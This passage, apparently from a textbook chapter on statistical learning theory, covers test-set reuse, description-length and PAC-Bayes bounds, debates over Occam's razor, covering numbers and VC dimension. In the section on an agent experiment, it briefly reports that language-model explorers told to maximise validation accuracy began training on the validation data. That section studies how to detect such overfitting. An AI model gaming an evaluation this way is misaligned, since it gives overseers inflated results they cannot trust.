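Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error explains only about one point of the drop.

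The pattern across models points to a cause of the drop other than overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so overfitting should have shrunk their lead over earlier models on the new ones, but the lead grew. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking barely changed. A method from before the era of deep networks lost 11.0 points on ImageNet, about as much as the best network, which lost 10.7. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were slightly harder. When they selected the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the original accuracies came back almost exactly. The experiment can't rule out a small amount of overfitting that is equal for all models, because that would look the same as harder images.

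Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test, since the organisers hold back a second test set from the same source. Dwork and colleagues cited these competitions in 2014 as clear evidence that participants overfit to the public scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) later examined about a hundred of them and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), found little sign of substantial overfitting. So overfitting happens in some competitions but doesn't seem to be typical.

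A leaderboard can mislead even without adaptivity if its readers don't know how many models were tested. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best would look about two standard deviations better than it was. The finite-class bound covers this case with |H| = 27, but a reader who sees only the published score will take |H| to be 1.

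One explanation for why reuse has done so little harm elsewhere, proposed by Mania and colleagues, is that the models are similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. For 50,000 images and a margin of one percentage point, the ordinary union bound, which counts near-copies as separate models, covers about 257,000 models fixed in advance. A version that uses similarity covers about four times as many. This is a modest gain, since a fourfold increase in |H| adds only 1.4 to ln |H|. Mania and colleagues get much larger gains under a further assumption about how the models' errors are related.

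Researchers may also use less information than they receive. Blum and Hardt note that someone who considers only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder, even if they see exact test scores.

Arora and Zhang ask how much information about the test set a published model can contain. They imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created and has learned nothing since, and they count the bits needed to tell this referee how to reproduce the model. The referee's knowledge is independent of the test set, so if b bits are enough, the model is one of about 2^b that were fixed in advance.

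The network's millions of parameters don't count toward the description length, because the referee can train a new network from the same public training data. The instruction to use momentum, an old optimisation technique, adds almost no bits. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, adds about 100, because researchers invented it after the ImageNet test set was created and may have adopted it because it did well there. For ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, Arora and Zhang count 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they count English words and whether the referee already knows an earlier network, AlexNet. The right category is missing from the model's top five answers on 4.49% of the 50,000 test images, which gives an upper limit on its true error of between 7.4% and 9.5%.

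The plain finite-class formula would allow a gap of 5.5 points for 426 bits, and a variance-sensitive version reduces this to 2.9. The weak point is the bit count. Arora and Zhang assume, for example, that a technical vocabulary of 875 words would be enough to describe how a network was trained, but they leave others to compile the vocabulary. They also can't test the description on a real referee.

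### An experiment with research agents

A language model can stand in for the referee, because it starts each session with no memory of the last. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to test the explanation directly. Their agents are all instances of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. An "explorer" tries to build the best model it can, training on one data set and receiving scores from a validation set. A "compressor" reads the record of this work and summarises the winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A "reproducer" then has to rebuild the model from only this prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set.

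The eight data sets cover census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film reviews, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. Each time an explorer set a new best validation score, Bertran and colleagues recorded a checkpoint and had a reproducer rebuild that model. With 32-token prompts, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 64-token prompts did no better.

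The prompts look like notes between colleagues. One for CIFAR-10 lists the type of network, the sizes of its layers, the learning rate and a few other settings. For a language model with about 30 non-standard choices, performance stayed about the same with a 16-token prompt and fell sharply with an eight-token one. With an empty prompt, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first model, so the prompts passed on what the explorer had learned.

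A reproducer counted as matching the explorer if its validation result was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. If the explorer's accuracy is 94%, a reproducer with 89.3% still passes. The test can therefore detect gross overfitting but not an inflation of one or two points, and good models often differ by only that much.

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer only one bit of feedback after each model, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight data sets, the explorer did at least as well on a separate holdout set as it had with exact scores.

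One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 queries and stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. When the explorer reaches its j-th improvement, the other j − 1 improvements fall somewhere among the remaining 49 queries, so the number of possible answer strings is at most the number of ways to choose j − 1 places out of 49. For j = 1 that is one, and for j = 7 it is about 14 million, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 arbitrary answers. Giving each of the seven checkpoints an equal share of δ, the gap at the j-th is at most

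√( ln(2Nⱼ/(δ/7)) / (2n) ),

where Nⱼ is the number of possible strings. With 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, this is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Exact scores for the same 50 models would give an allowance of about 20 points. The limits of 50 and seven have to be set in advance, since choosing them after seeing the answers would break the premise again.

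For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues use a tighter bound that takes the measured accuracy into account, as the variance-sensitive bounds do. The margins are then about 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the data set and the checkpoint. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margins. On some tasks the intervals for early and late models don't overlap, which shows at the stated confidence that the explorer made real progress.

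If short prompts can carry only general strategies, they should fail to reproduce gains that come from memorising the validation set. To test this, the researchers gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy. For several tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell short of the explorer at all 38, and at six of the other 64. This was an easy case, because the explorers overfitted heavily and the reproducers had no validation data to train on.

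Only part of this is a theorem. The one-bit bound applies to the explorer's own models, but the short-prompt bound applies only to the reproducer's model and is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt allows a gap of about 20 points on 5,000 examples. If a reproducer matches the explorer, that is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it does not bound the explorer's own gap.

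Both bounds also assume that the agents know nothing about the validation set except what passes through the prompt or the answers. Arora and Zhang's referee knows only what was known before anyone had used the test set, but Claude learned from text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet became public. Bertran and colleagues argue that memorised data probably played little role, because the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts failed. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, and suggest repeating the experiment with data collected after the model's training. Their holdout sets can't rule out memorisation for the public classification tasks, because they split one existing evaluation set at random into validation and holdout halves. Anything Claude had already learned about that set could raise both scores equally. The synthetic gene-expression data avoid this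 problem.

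## Giving some hypotheses more weight: description length and Occam's razor

The finite-class bound gives each hypothesis an equal share, δ/|H|, of the failure probability. The union bound also works with unequal shares, as long as they add up to at most δ. A developer who expects some filters to do well can therefore give them larger shares, which makes their allowances smaller, but must choose the shares before seeing the sample.

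### Unequal shares of δ

Give each hypothesis h a weight π(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and spend δπ(h) of the failure probability on h. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that h looks better than it is by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δπ(h) and solving for ε gives h its own allowance. The probability that at least one allowance fails is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

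R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If every weight is 1/|H|, then ln(1/π(h)) = ln |H|, and we get back the one-sided finite-class bound. Langford calls the weights a "prior", in quotation marks, because they need not express anyone's beliefs. The bound still holds if the weights are badly chosen, but some of δ is wasted on filters that turn out to be useless.

Suppose the provider has 5,000 one-word filters and suspects 50 of the words, such as "voucher" and "casino". It divides half of the total weight equally among the 50 suspected words and the other half equally among the remaining 4,950. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 1.9 percentage points for a suspected word and 2.5 for any other. Equal weights would give 2.4 for every word. The allowance therefore falls by almost half a point for the suspected words and rises by less than a tenth of a point for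 the others, because almost halving their weights adds only about ln 2 to the numerator.

The weighted bound also covers an infinite list of hypotheses h₁, h₂, h₃, …, where the finite-class bound is useless. For example, hₖ can have weight 1/(k(k + 1)), since these weights add up to 1. With the same 10,000 emails, the allowance is then 1.4 points for the first hypothesis, 2.9 for the thousandth and 3.9 for the millionth. The allowance for each hypothesis goes to zero as the sample grows, but no sample size makes it small for the whole list at once, because the weights must shrink towards zero.

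### Weights from description lengths

The developer still has to choose the weights, and one way is to use a language for describing filters. Suppose each filter has a description made of 0s and 1s, and no description is the beginning of another. Such a code is called prefix-free, and a reader of it always knows where a description ends. If L(h) is the length of h's description in bits, Kraft's inequality holds:

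the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all h is at most 1.

To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin until the results spell out some filter's description. A particular description of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). Two different descriptions can't both come up, because one would then be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

This means that π(h) = 2^(−L(h)) is a legitimate choice of weights. Each bit of description then costs ln 2, or about 0.69:

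R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Without the prefix-free condition, the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2^L strings of each length L would together contribute 1 to the sum. Putting each file's length in front turns ordinary files into a prefix-free code. In a standard code for whole numbers, the length of a 10,000-bit file takes 27 bits. We can also turn weights into a code by giving each h a description of log₂(1/π(h)) bits, rounded up.

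The table gives the allowance in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

| Description length in bits | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 5.9 |

Suppose a 100-bit filter has a measured error of 10% on 10,000 emails, and a 10,000-bit filter makes no errors on them. The bound limits the short filter's true error to 16.0% and the long filter's to 58.9%. The sharper version for filters without errors lowers the second figure to 50.0%, which is no better than tossing a coin. This weak guarantee is reasonable because the labels of 10,000 emails take 10,000 bits to write down, so a rule of that length may do little more than store them. The long filter could still be excellent, but the provider would need about 960,000 emails to reduce its allowance to 6.0 points.

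### Choosing a hypothesis by its bound

Because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, the developer can choose the hypothesis that minimises the bound's right-hand side instead of the one with the smallest measured error. This is structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. In its usual form, the developer defines a sequence of classes, gives each class a weight, and divides that weight among the class's members.

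The filters in this example look for up to k words from a dictionary of 5,000. Each value of k from one to four defines a class, and each class gets a weight of 1/4. The measured errors in the table are invented, and the other columns follow from the bound for 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05.

| Words allowed | Lowest measured error | Allowance (points) | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 2.5 | 16.3% |
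| 2 | 10.1% | 3.2 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 3.8 | **11.7%** |
| 4 | 7.6% | 4.2 | 11.8% |

ERM on the largest class would return the four-word filter, but SRM returns the three-word filter. SRM needs no validation set, so all the labelled emails can be used for training.

The proof of the ERM guarantee carries over to SRM. Write ε(h) for the allowance of h, with 2/δ in place of 1/δ so that it covers both directions. If ĥ is the filter that SRM returns, then for every h

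R(ĥ) ≤ R(h) + 2ε(h).

SRM therefore does almost as well as the best filter with a large weight, but it may do much worse than an excellent filter with a tiny weight. Tom Sterkenburg, in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), argues that this is a good trade-off. In one example, there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The allowance is about half of what ERM on the largest class would need if the 25th class already contains the best hypothesis, and about 2% larger than ERM's if only the last class contains it.

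Decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about its features, illustrate how to find a practical code. Langford describes a tree by the choices the learning algorithm made while growing it. Suppose each email has 20 yes-or-no features. At each step the algorithm either adds a question about one of the 20 or stops, so each choice has 21 options and takes log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits to record. A tree with seven questions has eight end points, so describing it takes 15 choices plus one bit for the label at each end point, or about 74 bits in total. This gives an allowance of 5.2 percentage points on 10,000 emails.

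Langford calculated the bound for trees trained on all the available data and compared it with a test on a held-out 20% of the data. The bound was never vacuous, and on the smaller data sets it was sometimes better than the test. Small data sets tend to produce small trees, and a fifth of a small data set is too little for a good test. With the square-root formula, δ = 0.05 and equal measured errors, the bound is tighter than the test only if the description is no longer than 17 bits.

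Langford also warns against assuming that minimising a bound is always a good way to learn. The filter with the lowest upper limit may not have the lowest true error. In the table above, the limits for three and four words differ by only 0.1 points, and the four-word filter may well be better. Finding the minimum can also take too much computation.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Weights on single hypotheses don't work for a filter with a real-valued setting, such as a threshold between 0 and 1. If we spread the weight evenly over all thresholds, each one has weight zero, and ln(1/π(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this because they apply to a distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. The provider draws a new filter from Q for each email. The true and measured errors of this randomised classifier, R(Q) and R̂(Q), are averages over Q.

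A distribution P, fixed before the data, takes the place of the weights. The provider may choose Q after seeing the data, and pays for the difference between Q and P. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(Q‖P) = E[ ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ], where h is drawn from Q.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / (2n) ).

If Q always returns the same hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is the weighted bound with an extra ln(n + 1), which is 9.2 for 10,000 emails. If P is uniform over thresholds from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform over an interval of width 0.01, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6, and the allowance is 2.9 points. Drawing from such a narrow interval loses little accuracy because neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same mistakes. The ordinary union bound counts each of these thresholds separately.

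Langford gives a short proof. For a filter with true error p, let b(k) be the probability of exactly k errors on n emails, and let K be the number it actually makes. The expected value of 1/b(K) is the sum of b(k)/b(k) over the possible values of k, which is at most n + 1. This also holds on average over filters drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average of 1/b(K) under P is therefore at most (n + 1)/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nothing so far involves Q. Because the logarithm is concave, every Q satisfies

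average of ln(1/b(K)) under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of 1/b(K) under P).

The last term is at most ln((n + 1)/δ). The exponential method behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(1/b(K)) is at least 2n(K/n − p)². The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so 2n(R(Q) − R̂(Q))² is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ). Solving for the gap R(Q) − R̂(Q) gives the bound.

Langford applies it to linear classifiers, which mark an email as spam if a weighted sum of its features is positive. P is a normal distribution over the weights, centred on zero with standard deviation 1. Q is the same distribution, shifted by a distance μ towards the learned weights. The divergence is μ²/2, however many features there are. For μ = 10 it is 50, the same penalty as for a 72-bit description. A larger μ makes classifiers drawn from Q agree more often with the learned classifier, but it also increases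 the penalty.

Langford tried this with support vector machines on eight data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples. The bounds were tight enough to be informative but looser than those from a test set. They apply directly only to the randomised classifier, but if a majority vote under Q gets an email wrong, at least half of Q's filters do too, so the vote's true error is at most twice R(Q). Description lengths and PAC-Bayes bounds are also the main tools for bounding the error of large neural networks.

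### Occam algorithms

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations when both fit the evidence. The description-length bound looks like a proof of this principle because a shorter rule gets a tighter guarantee. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the bound a formal justification of the razor.

The argument from the bound to Occam's razor requires the theorem, which nobody in the dispute doubts, and three further premises: that the guarantee is tight because the hypothesis is simple, that description length measures simplicity, and that the razor is a claim about accurate prediction.

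Blumer and his co-authors started this line of work in 1987 with *Occam's razor*. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits the sample is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. They therefore allowed the algorithm to return a rule longer than the shortest one. Suppose that some rule with an ℓ-bit description labels every example correctly. An Occam algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a rule that makes no errors on the n examples and has a description of at most ℓ^c·n^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1 are constants.

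Since α is below 1, the description may grow with the sample, but only more slowly. The bound for rules that make no errors on the sample therefore goes to zero as the sample grows. With ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, the algorithm may return a rule of 10,000 bits from 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless. With a million examples the limit is 100,000 bits and the true error is at most about 6.9%, and with 100 million examples the error is at most about 0.7%. The algorithm only has to compress the labels somewhat, rather than find the simplest rule.

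### Scarcity or simplicity

In their recent survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira still present this theorem as Occam's razor. They say it works because there are too few short models for a bad one to be likely to fit all the data. This explanation depends on the number of short models, and critics of the razor argument say that only the number matters. Judea Pearl wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

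In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi constructs a test case by numbering all possible classification rules in a fixed order and keeping only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. There are about n/ln n such primes, and the bound for rules without errors applies to this short list as it does to any other.

For n = 10,000 there are 1,229 primes. If one of these rules makes no errors on the sample, its true error is at most 0.1% with 95% probability. But nearly all the rules are very long. For m = 7, the rule's number already has almost 700,000 digits and takes 2.3 million bits to write out, so the description-length bound would be vacuous.

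Any class of M hypotheses can be encoded in log₂ M bits, rounded up, by numbering its members. "The rule with number m^(m^m) for m = 7" is a short description, but so is "the 312th rule on the list" for any list of 1,229 rules. Shalizi adds that a random set of rules would do as well as the primes if it were equally sparse. If being on a short list is enough to make a rule simple, then "simple" means only that the rule belongs to a small set.

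Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) makes the same point with a parallel theorem. The proof for Occam algorithms assumes only that the algorithm chooses from at most C hypotheses, so an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that chooses from the C most complex hypotheses needs the same number of examples. If the Occam theorem justified a preference for simple hypotheses, the Anti-Occam theorem would justify a preference for complex ones.

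Both theorems require the restricted set to contain a hypothesis that fits the sample. Herrmann argues that we must assume the set contains a hypothesis similar enough to the correct rule, because we don't know that rule in advance. Under that assumption, the complex set would work as well as the simple one.

### The reply, and what it concedes

In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that the two sets are not symmetrical. There may be no most complex hypotheses, because we can always lengthen a program without changing what it does. We could count only the shortest program for each rule, but finding it can be NP-hard.

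They also reject the similarity assumption. An Occam algorithm's length limit is never below ℓ, so its set always includes the correct rule. If we don't know ℓ, we can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until some rule fits. This works because there is a minimum length and there are few short descriptions.

Assuming only that the correct rule is complex does not give a useful bound. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, so there are about 2^(1,000,000) ways to label them. If we know that the correct rule can be described in at most 100 bits, about 1,500 examples are enough for a true error of at most 5% with δ = 0.05. If we know only that its description needs more than 100 bits, almost every labelling is still possible, and the same bound requires over 14 million examples.

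The bound for Shalizi's prime-numbered rules is correct, but it applies only if one of those rules fits the sample, and there's no reason to expect that. Keinath-Esmail and Louis use a similar class of their own to show that such a restriction helps only someone who already knows that the class contains the correct rule. Preferring rules with short descriptions doesn't avoid this problem, because averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, it predicts no better than guessing.

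So the reply defends Occam algorithms as a practical way to search when we know little about the correct rule, but it doesn't defend the razor. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that the theorem's guarantee comes from the size of the set, that its members may be simple or complex, and that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They consider the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor "decorative prose".

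Board and Pitt proved a partial converse to the result that Occam algorithms can learn in 1990. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, and adding a list of exceptions to a rule never takes us outside the class, then an Occam algorithm can learn it too. The Occam algorithm runs the learner on the sample, then adds to the learner's rule a list of the few examples it gets wrong. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed a technical limitation from this result in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. But the converse shows only that an Occam algorithm exists, and some other algorithm may learn the class faster.

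### Which language, and which kind of simplicity

The premise that description length measures simplicity is doubtful even without these counterexamples, because the same filter may take 100 bits in one language and 10,000 in another. If its measured error on 10,000 emails is 10%, the upper bound on its true error is 16.0% using the first language and 68.9% using the second. Both bounds are valid if the developer fixed the languages in advance, and they are consistent because an upper bound can be loose. *Understanding Machine Learning* accordingly retracts most of its remark about the razor and concludes that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

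A developer who can't decide between two languages can put one bit in front of each description to show which language it uses. The extra bit leaves the allowance for the 100-bit filter at 6.0 points, so the choice among a few languages matters little. But the developer can't try every possible language, because for any given filter, some language describes it in one bit.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis see the dependence on language as a fact about learning, not a defect of the theorem. For some kinds of logical rule, finding one that fits the sample is NP-hard, but finding one in a different, more general notation is easy. In a comment on their paper, Shalizi thinks Herrmann's Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined after all. They depend on the language, but so do the original Occam algorithms.

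Shalizi also says the razor is supposed to lead to the truth, not to better predictions. A model we know to be false can predict better than the correct one if the correct one needs more data than we have. The bound limits a rule's error rate on fresh examples, but a low error rate doesn't show that the rule describes how the data came about.

Sterkenburg defends a more modest razor that applies to classes. In an earlier paper with the same main title (2023), Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants a strong guarantee from ERM has a reason to choose a simple class, meaning one that can fit few patterns. A class of five very complicated rules is simple in this sense. How simple a class we can choose depends on our knowledge of the subject, because a class that is too simple may contain no good rule. The later paper extends the argument to SRM. If we give up a little fit to stay in an early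 class, we gain a lot when that class contains a good rule, and we will usually see a high measured error when it doesn't. This advice about how to search doesn't assume that the world is simple.

The theorem can give only a limited number of hypotheses a good guarantee. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, no choice of weights gives more than 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses an allowance of 6.0 points or less. The bound holds whether we give the large weights to short rules, prime-numbered rules or rules that an expert recommends. Whether any of those rules has a low error rate depends on the data.

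## From counting hypotheses to measuring infinite classes

The finite-class bound contains ln |H|, so it is infinite when H is infinite. Giving the hypotheses unequal weights doesn't help if a filter's setting can be any real number, and PAC-Bayes bounds help only if the provider draws its filter at random. Yet the error of a filter with a real-valued threshold is easy to estimate from a sample.

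Suppose a program gives every email a spam score x, and an email provider runs it on 10,000 spam emails. A filter that blocks emails that score above t lets through a share F(t) = P(x ≤ t) of all spam and a share F̂(t) of the 10,000 emails. Let the hypothesis hₜ have a loss of 1 if x ≤ t and 0 otherwise. Its true error is then F(t) and its measured error is F̂(t).

Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the largest gap between F̂ and F goes to zero as the sample grows. Alon and colleagues mention that some authors call this the fundamental theorem of mathematical statistics. The provider wants a numerical bound on the gap that holds simultaneously, with δ = 0.05, for all 2³² values of t that fit in 32 bits. For a single t fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.4 percentage points.

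### Counting the values a computer can store

A program that stores t in 32 bits can only ever return one of 2³² thresholds, so the finite-class bound applies with ln |H| = 32 ln 2, or about 22.2. The allowance is 3.6 points. A class with p such parameters has at most 2^(32p) members, which gives

ln |H| ≤ 22.2p.

*Understanding Machine Learning* calls this the "discretization trick" and recommends it for rough estimates. For a linear classifier with 100 weights trained on 10,000 emails, the trick gives an allowance of 33 percentage points.

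The argument is correct, but its result depends on how many bits the computer uses for each number. With 64-bit numbers, the allowance rises to 4.9 points for the threshold and 47 points for the linear classifier, although the extra digits hardly change what either can do. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, again objects that a count leaves out how similar the hypotheses are.

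### Covering the class with representatives

We can use this similarity by applying the finite-class bound to a few representatives. Suppose that N hypotheses, fixed before the data, form an r-cover of H. This means that every h in H has a representative whose loss differs from its own by at most r on every possible example. The true errors of h and its representative then differ by at most r, and so do their measured errors. The gap of h is therefore at most 2r larger than its representative's gap, and with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

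|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ) + 2r.

A smaller r makes the second term smaller but requires more representatives. Kakade states a theorem of this form in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* and chooses the r that minimises the total. The provider never has to construct the cover, since it appears only in the proof.

For a class with p real-valued weights, N can be calculated. Let the weights form a vector of length at most B, and suppose that moving this vector by a distance ρ changes the loss on any example by at most Gρ. A loss with this property is Lipschitz with constant G. Now choose weight vectors that are more than ρ apart until no more fit. Every other weight vector is then within ρ of a chosen one, so the chosen vectors form a cover with r = Gρ. Balls of radius ρ/2 around them do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius B + ρ/2. Comparing volumes in p dimensions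 gives

N ≤ (1 + 2B/ρ)^p = (1 + 2BG/r)^p.

Suppose the linear classifier has 100 weights and BG = 10. Its loss must change gradually with the score, as the hinge loss capped at 1 does. The table gives the two parts of the bound in percentage points, for 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05.

| Radius r | Allowance for the representatives | Cost of the approximation, 2r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.3 | 20.0 | 36.3 |
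| 0.01 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| 0.006 | 20.2 | 1.2 | **21.4** |
| 0.001 | 22.3 | 0.2 | 22.5 |
| 0.000001 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |

The best total is well below the 33 points from counting 32-bit numbers, and it does not depend on how the computer stores numbers. Using a much finer cover than necessary increases the total only slightly, because r appears only inside a logarithm in the first term. If r is about 1/√n, the total is of order √(p ln n/n).

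This kind of cover doesn't work for the spam scores. However close two thresholds are, their losses differ by 1 on an email whose score falls between them, such as a score of 0.505 for thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51. The argument can still be saved because such emails are rare. If F is continuous, we can choose 999 thresholds that divide the distribution of scores into 1,000 parts with a probability of 0.001 each. Neither F nor F̂ decreases as t increases, so between two neighbouring thresholds each function stays between its values at those thresholds. The gap at any t is then at most 0.1 points larger than the largest gap at the 999 thresholds, and the total allowance is 2.4 points. The provider doesn't know these thresholds, because they depend on F, but they don't depend on the sample, which is all the proof requires.

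### Counting the labellings of a sample

Building covers of this kind requires knowing something about the distribution or how the loss depends on the parameters. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a count that does not depend on either. If we sort the 10,000 scores, a threshold can fall below all of them, above all of them or between two neighbours, so the infinitely many thresholds can label the sample in only 10,001 ways. The growth function Γ(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any n points. For thresholds, Γ(n) = n + 1.

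We cannot substitute 10,001 for |H| in the finite-class bound to get an allowance of 2.5 points, because the 10,001 thresholds that represent the labellings depend on where the scores fell. Karlin (2017) warns about this in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*. The proof avoids the problem with a ghost sample, a second sample of n examples that nobody collects. *A second look at the theory of generalization* divides the argument into three steps.

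The first step replaces the true error with the measured error on the ghost sample. Suppose some h has a gap above ε on the real sample. For any n and ε at which the final bound is useful, the measured error of h on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least 1/2. When it is, the two measured errors of h differ by more than ε/2. So the probability that some h in the class has a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that some h has measured errors on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2.

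In the second step, we pool the 2n examples and split them at random into a real half and a ghost half, which gives the same distribution as drawing two samples. The class can label the pool in at most Γ(2n) ways, and these labellings depend on the pool but not on the split. We can therefore fix the pool, treat only the split as random, and apply the union bound over the labellings.

The third step handles one labelling. Its error on the real half and its error on the ghost half lie equally far on either side of its error on the pool, so a difference of ε/2 between the halves means that the real half is off by ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement and limits the probability of this to 2exp(−nε²/8). Multiplying by 2 for the first step and by Γ(2n) for the second gives

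P(some h in H has |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε) ≤ 4Γ(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all gaps are then at most

√( (8/n) (ln Γ(2n) + ln(4/δ)) ).

For the spam scores, Γ(20,000) is 20,001 and the allowance is 10.7 points, three times the allowance from counting all 2³² thresholds. The smaller logarithm lowers the allowance, but replacing ε by ε/4 multiplies it by four. This bound would be the tighter of the two only if the provider stored its threshold with more than 324 bits.

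*The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) avoids some of the loss by using the ghost sample only to bound the expected value of the largest gap. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this property, shows that the largest gap is rarely far above its expectation. This reduces the allowance to 6.0 points.

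The ghost sample argument also works for filters that make no errors on the sample. Karlin pairs each real example with a ghost example and tosses a coin to decide which goes into which half. A labelling with at least εn/2 mistakes has none in the real half only if they all land in the ghost half, which happens with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h that makes no errors on the sample has a true error of at most (2/n) log₂(2Γ(2n)/δ).

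For example, suppose some threshold separates spam from genuine mail perfectly, and the provider chooses a threshold that makes no errors on 10,000 labelled emails. Karlin's bound on its true error is 0.39%, and counting 32-bit thresholds gives 0.25%. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a direct argument that lowers the bound to 0.04% without counting thresholds. The chosen threshold can have an error above ε only if the sample has no email in the stretch of probability ε just below the perfect threshold, or none in the stretch just above it. The probability of this is at most 2e^(−εn).

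### VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold lets through the email with the higher score and blocks the one with the lower score. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. Linear classifiers with p weights have VC dimension p if their boundary must pass through the origin. They can't shatter p + 1 emails because some email's features are always a weighted sum of the others', and certain labels for the others then force its label.

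For a class of VC dimension d, the growth function is 2ⁿ up to n = d. Beyond that it can grow only like a polynomial:

Γ(n) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d.

This is Sauer's lemma, which Shelah and Perles also found independently. For d = 10, a pool of 20,000 examples has about 10^6,020 possible labellings, and the class can produce at most about 10^37 of them.

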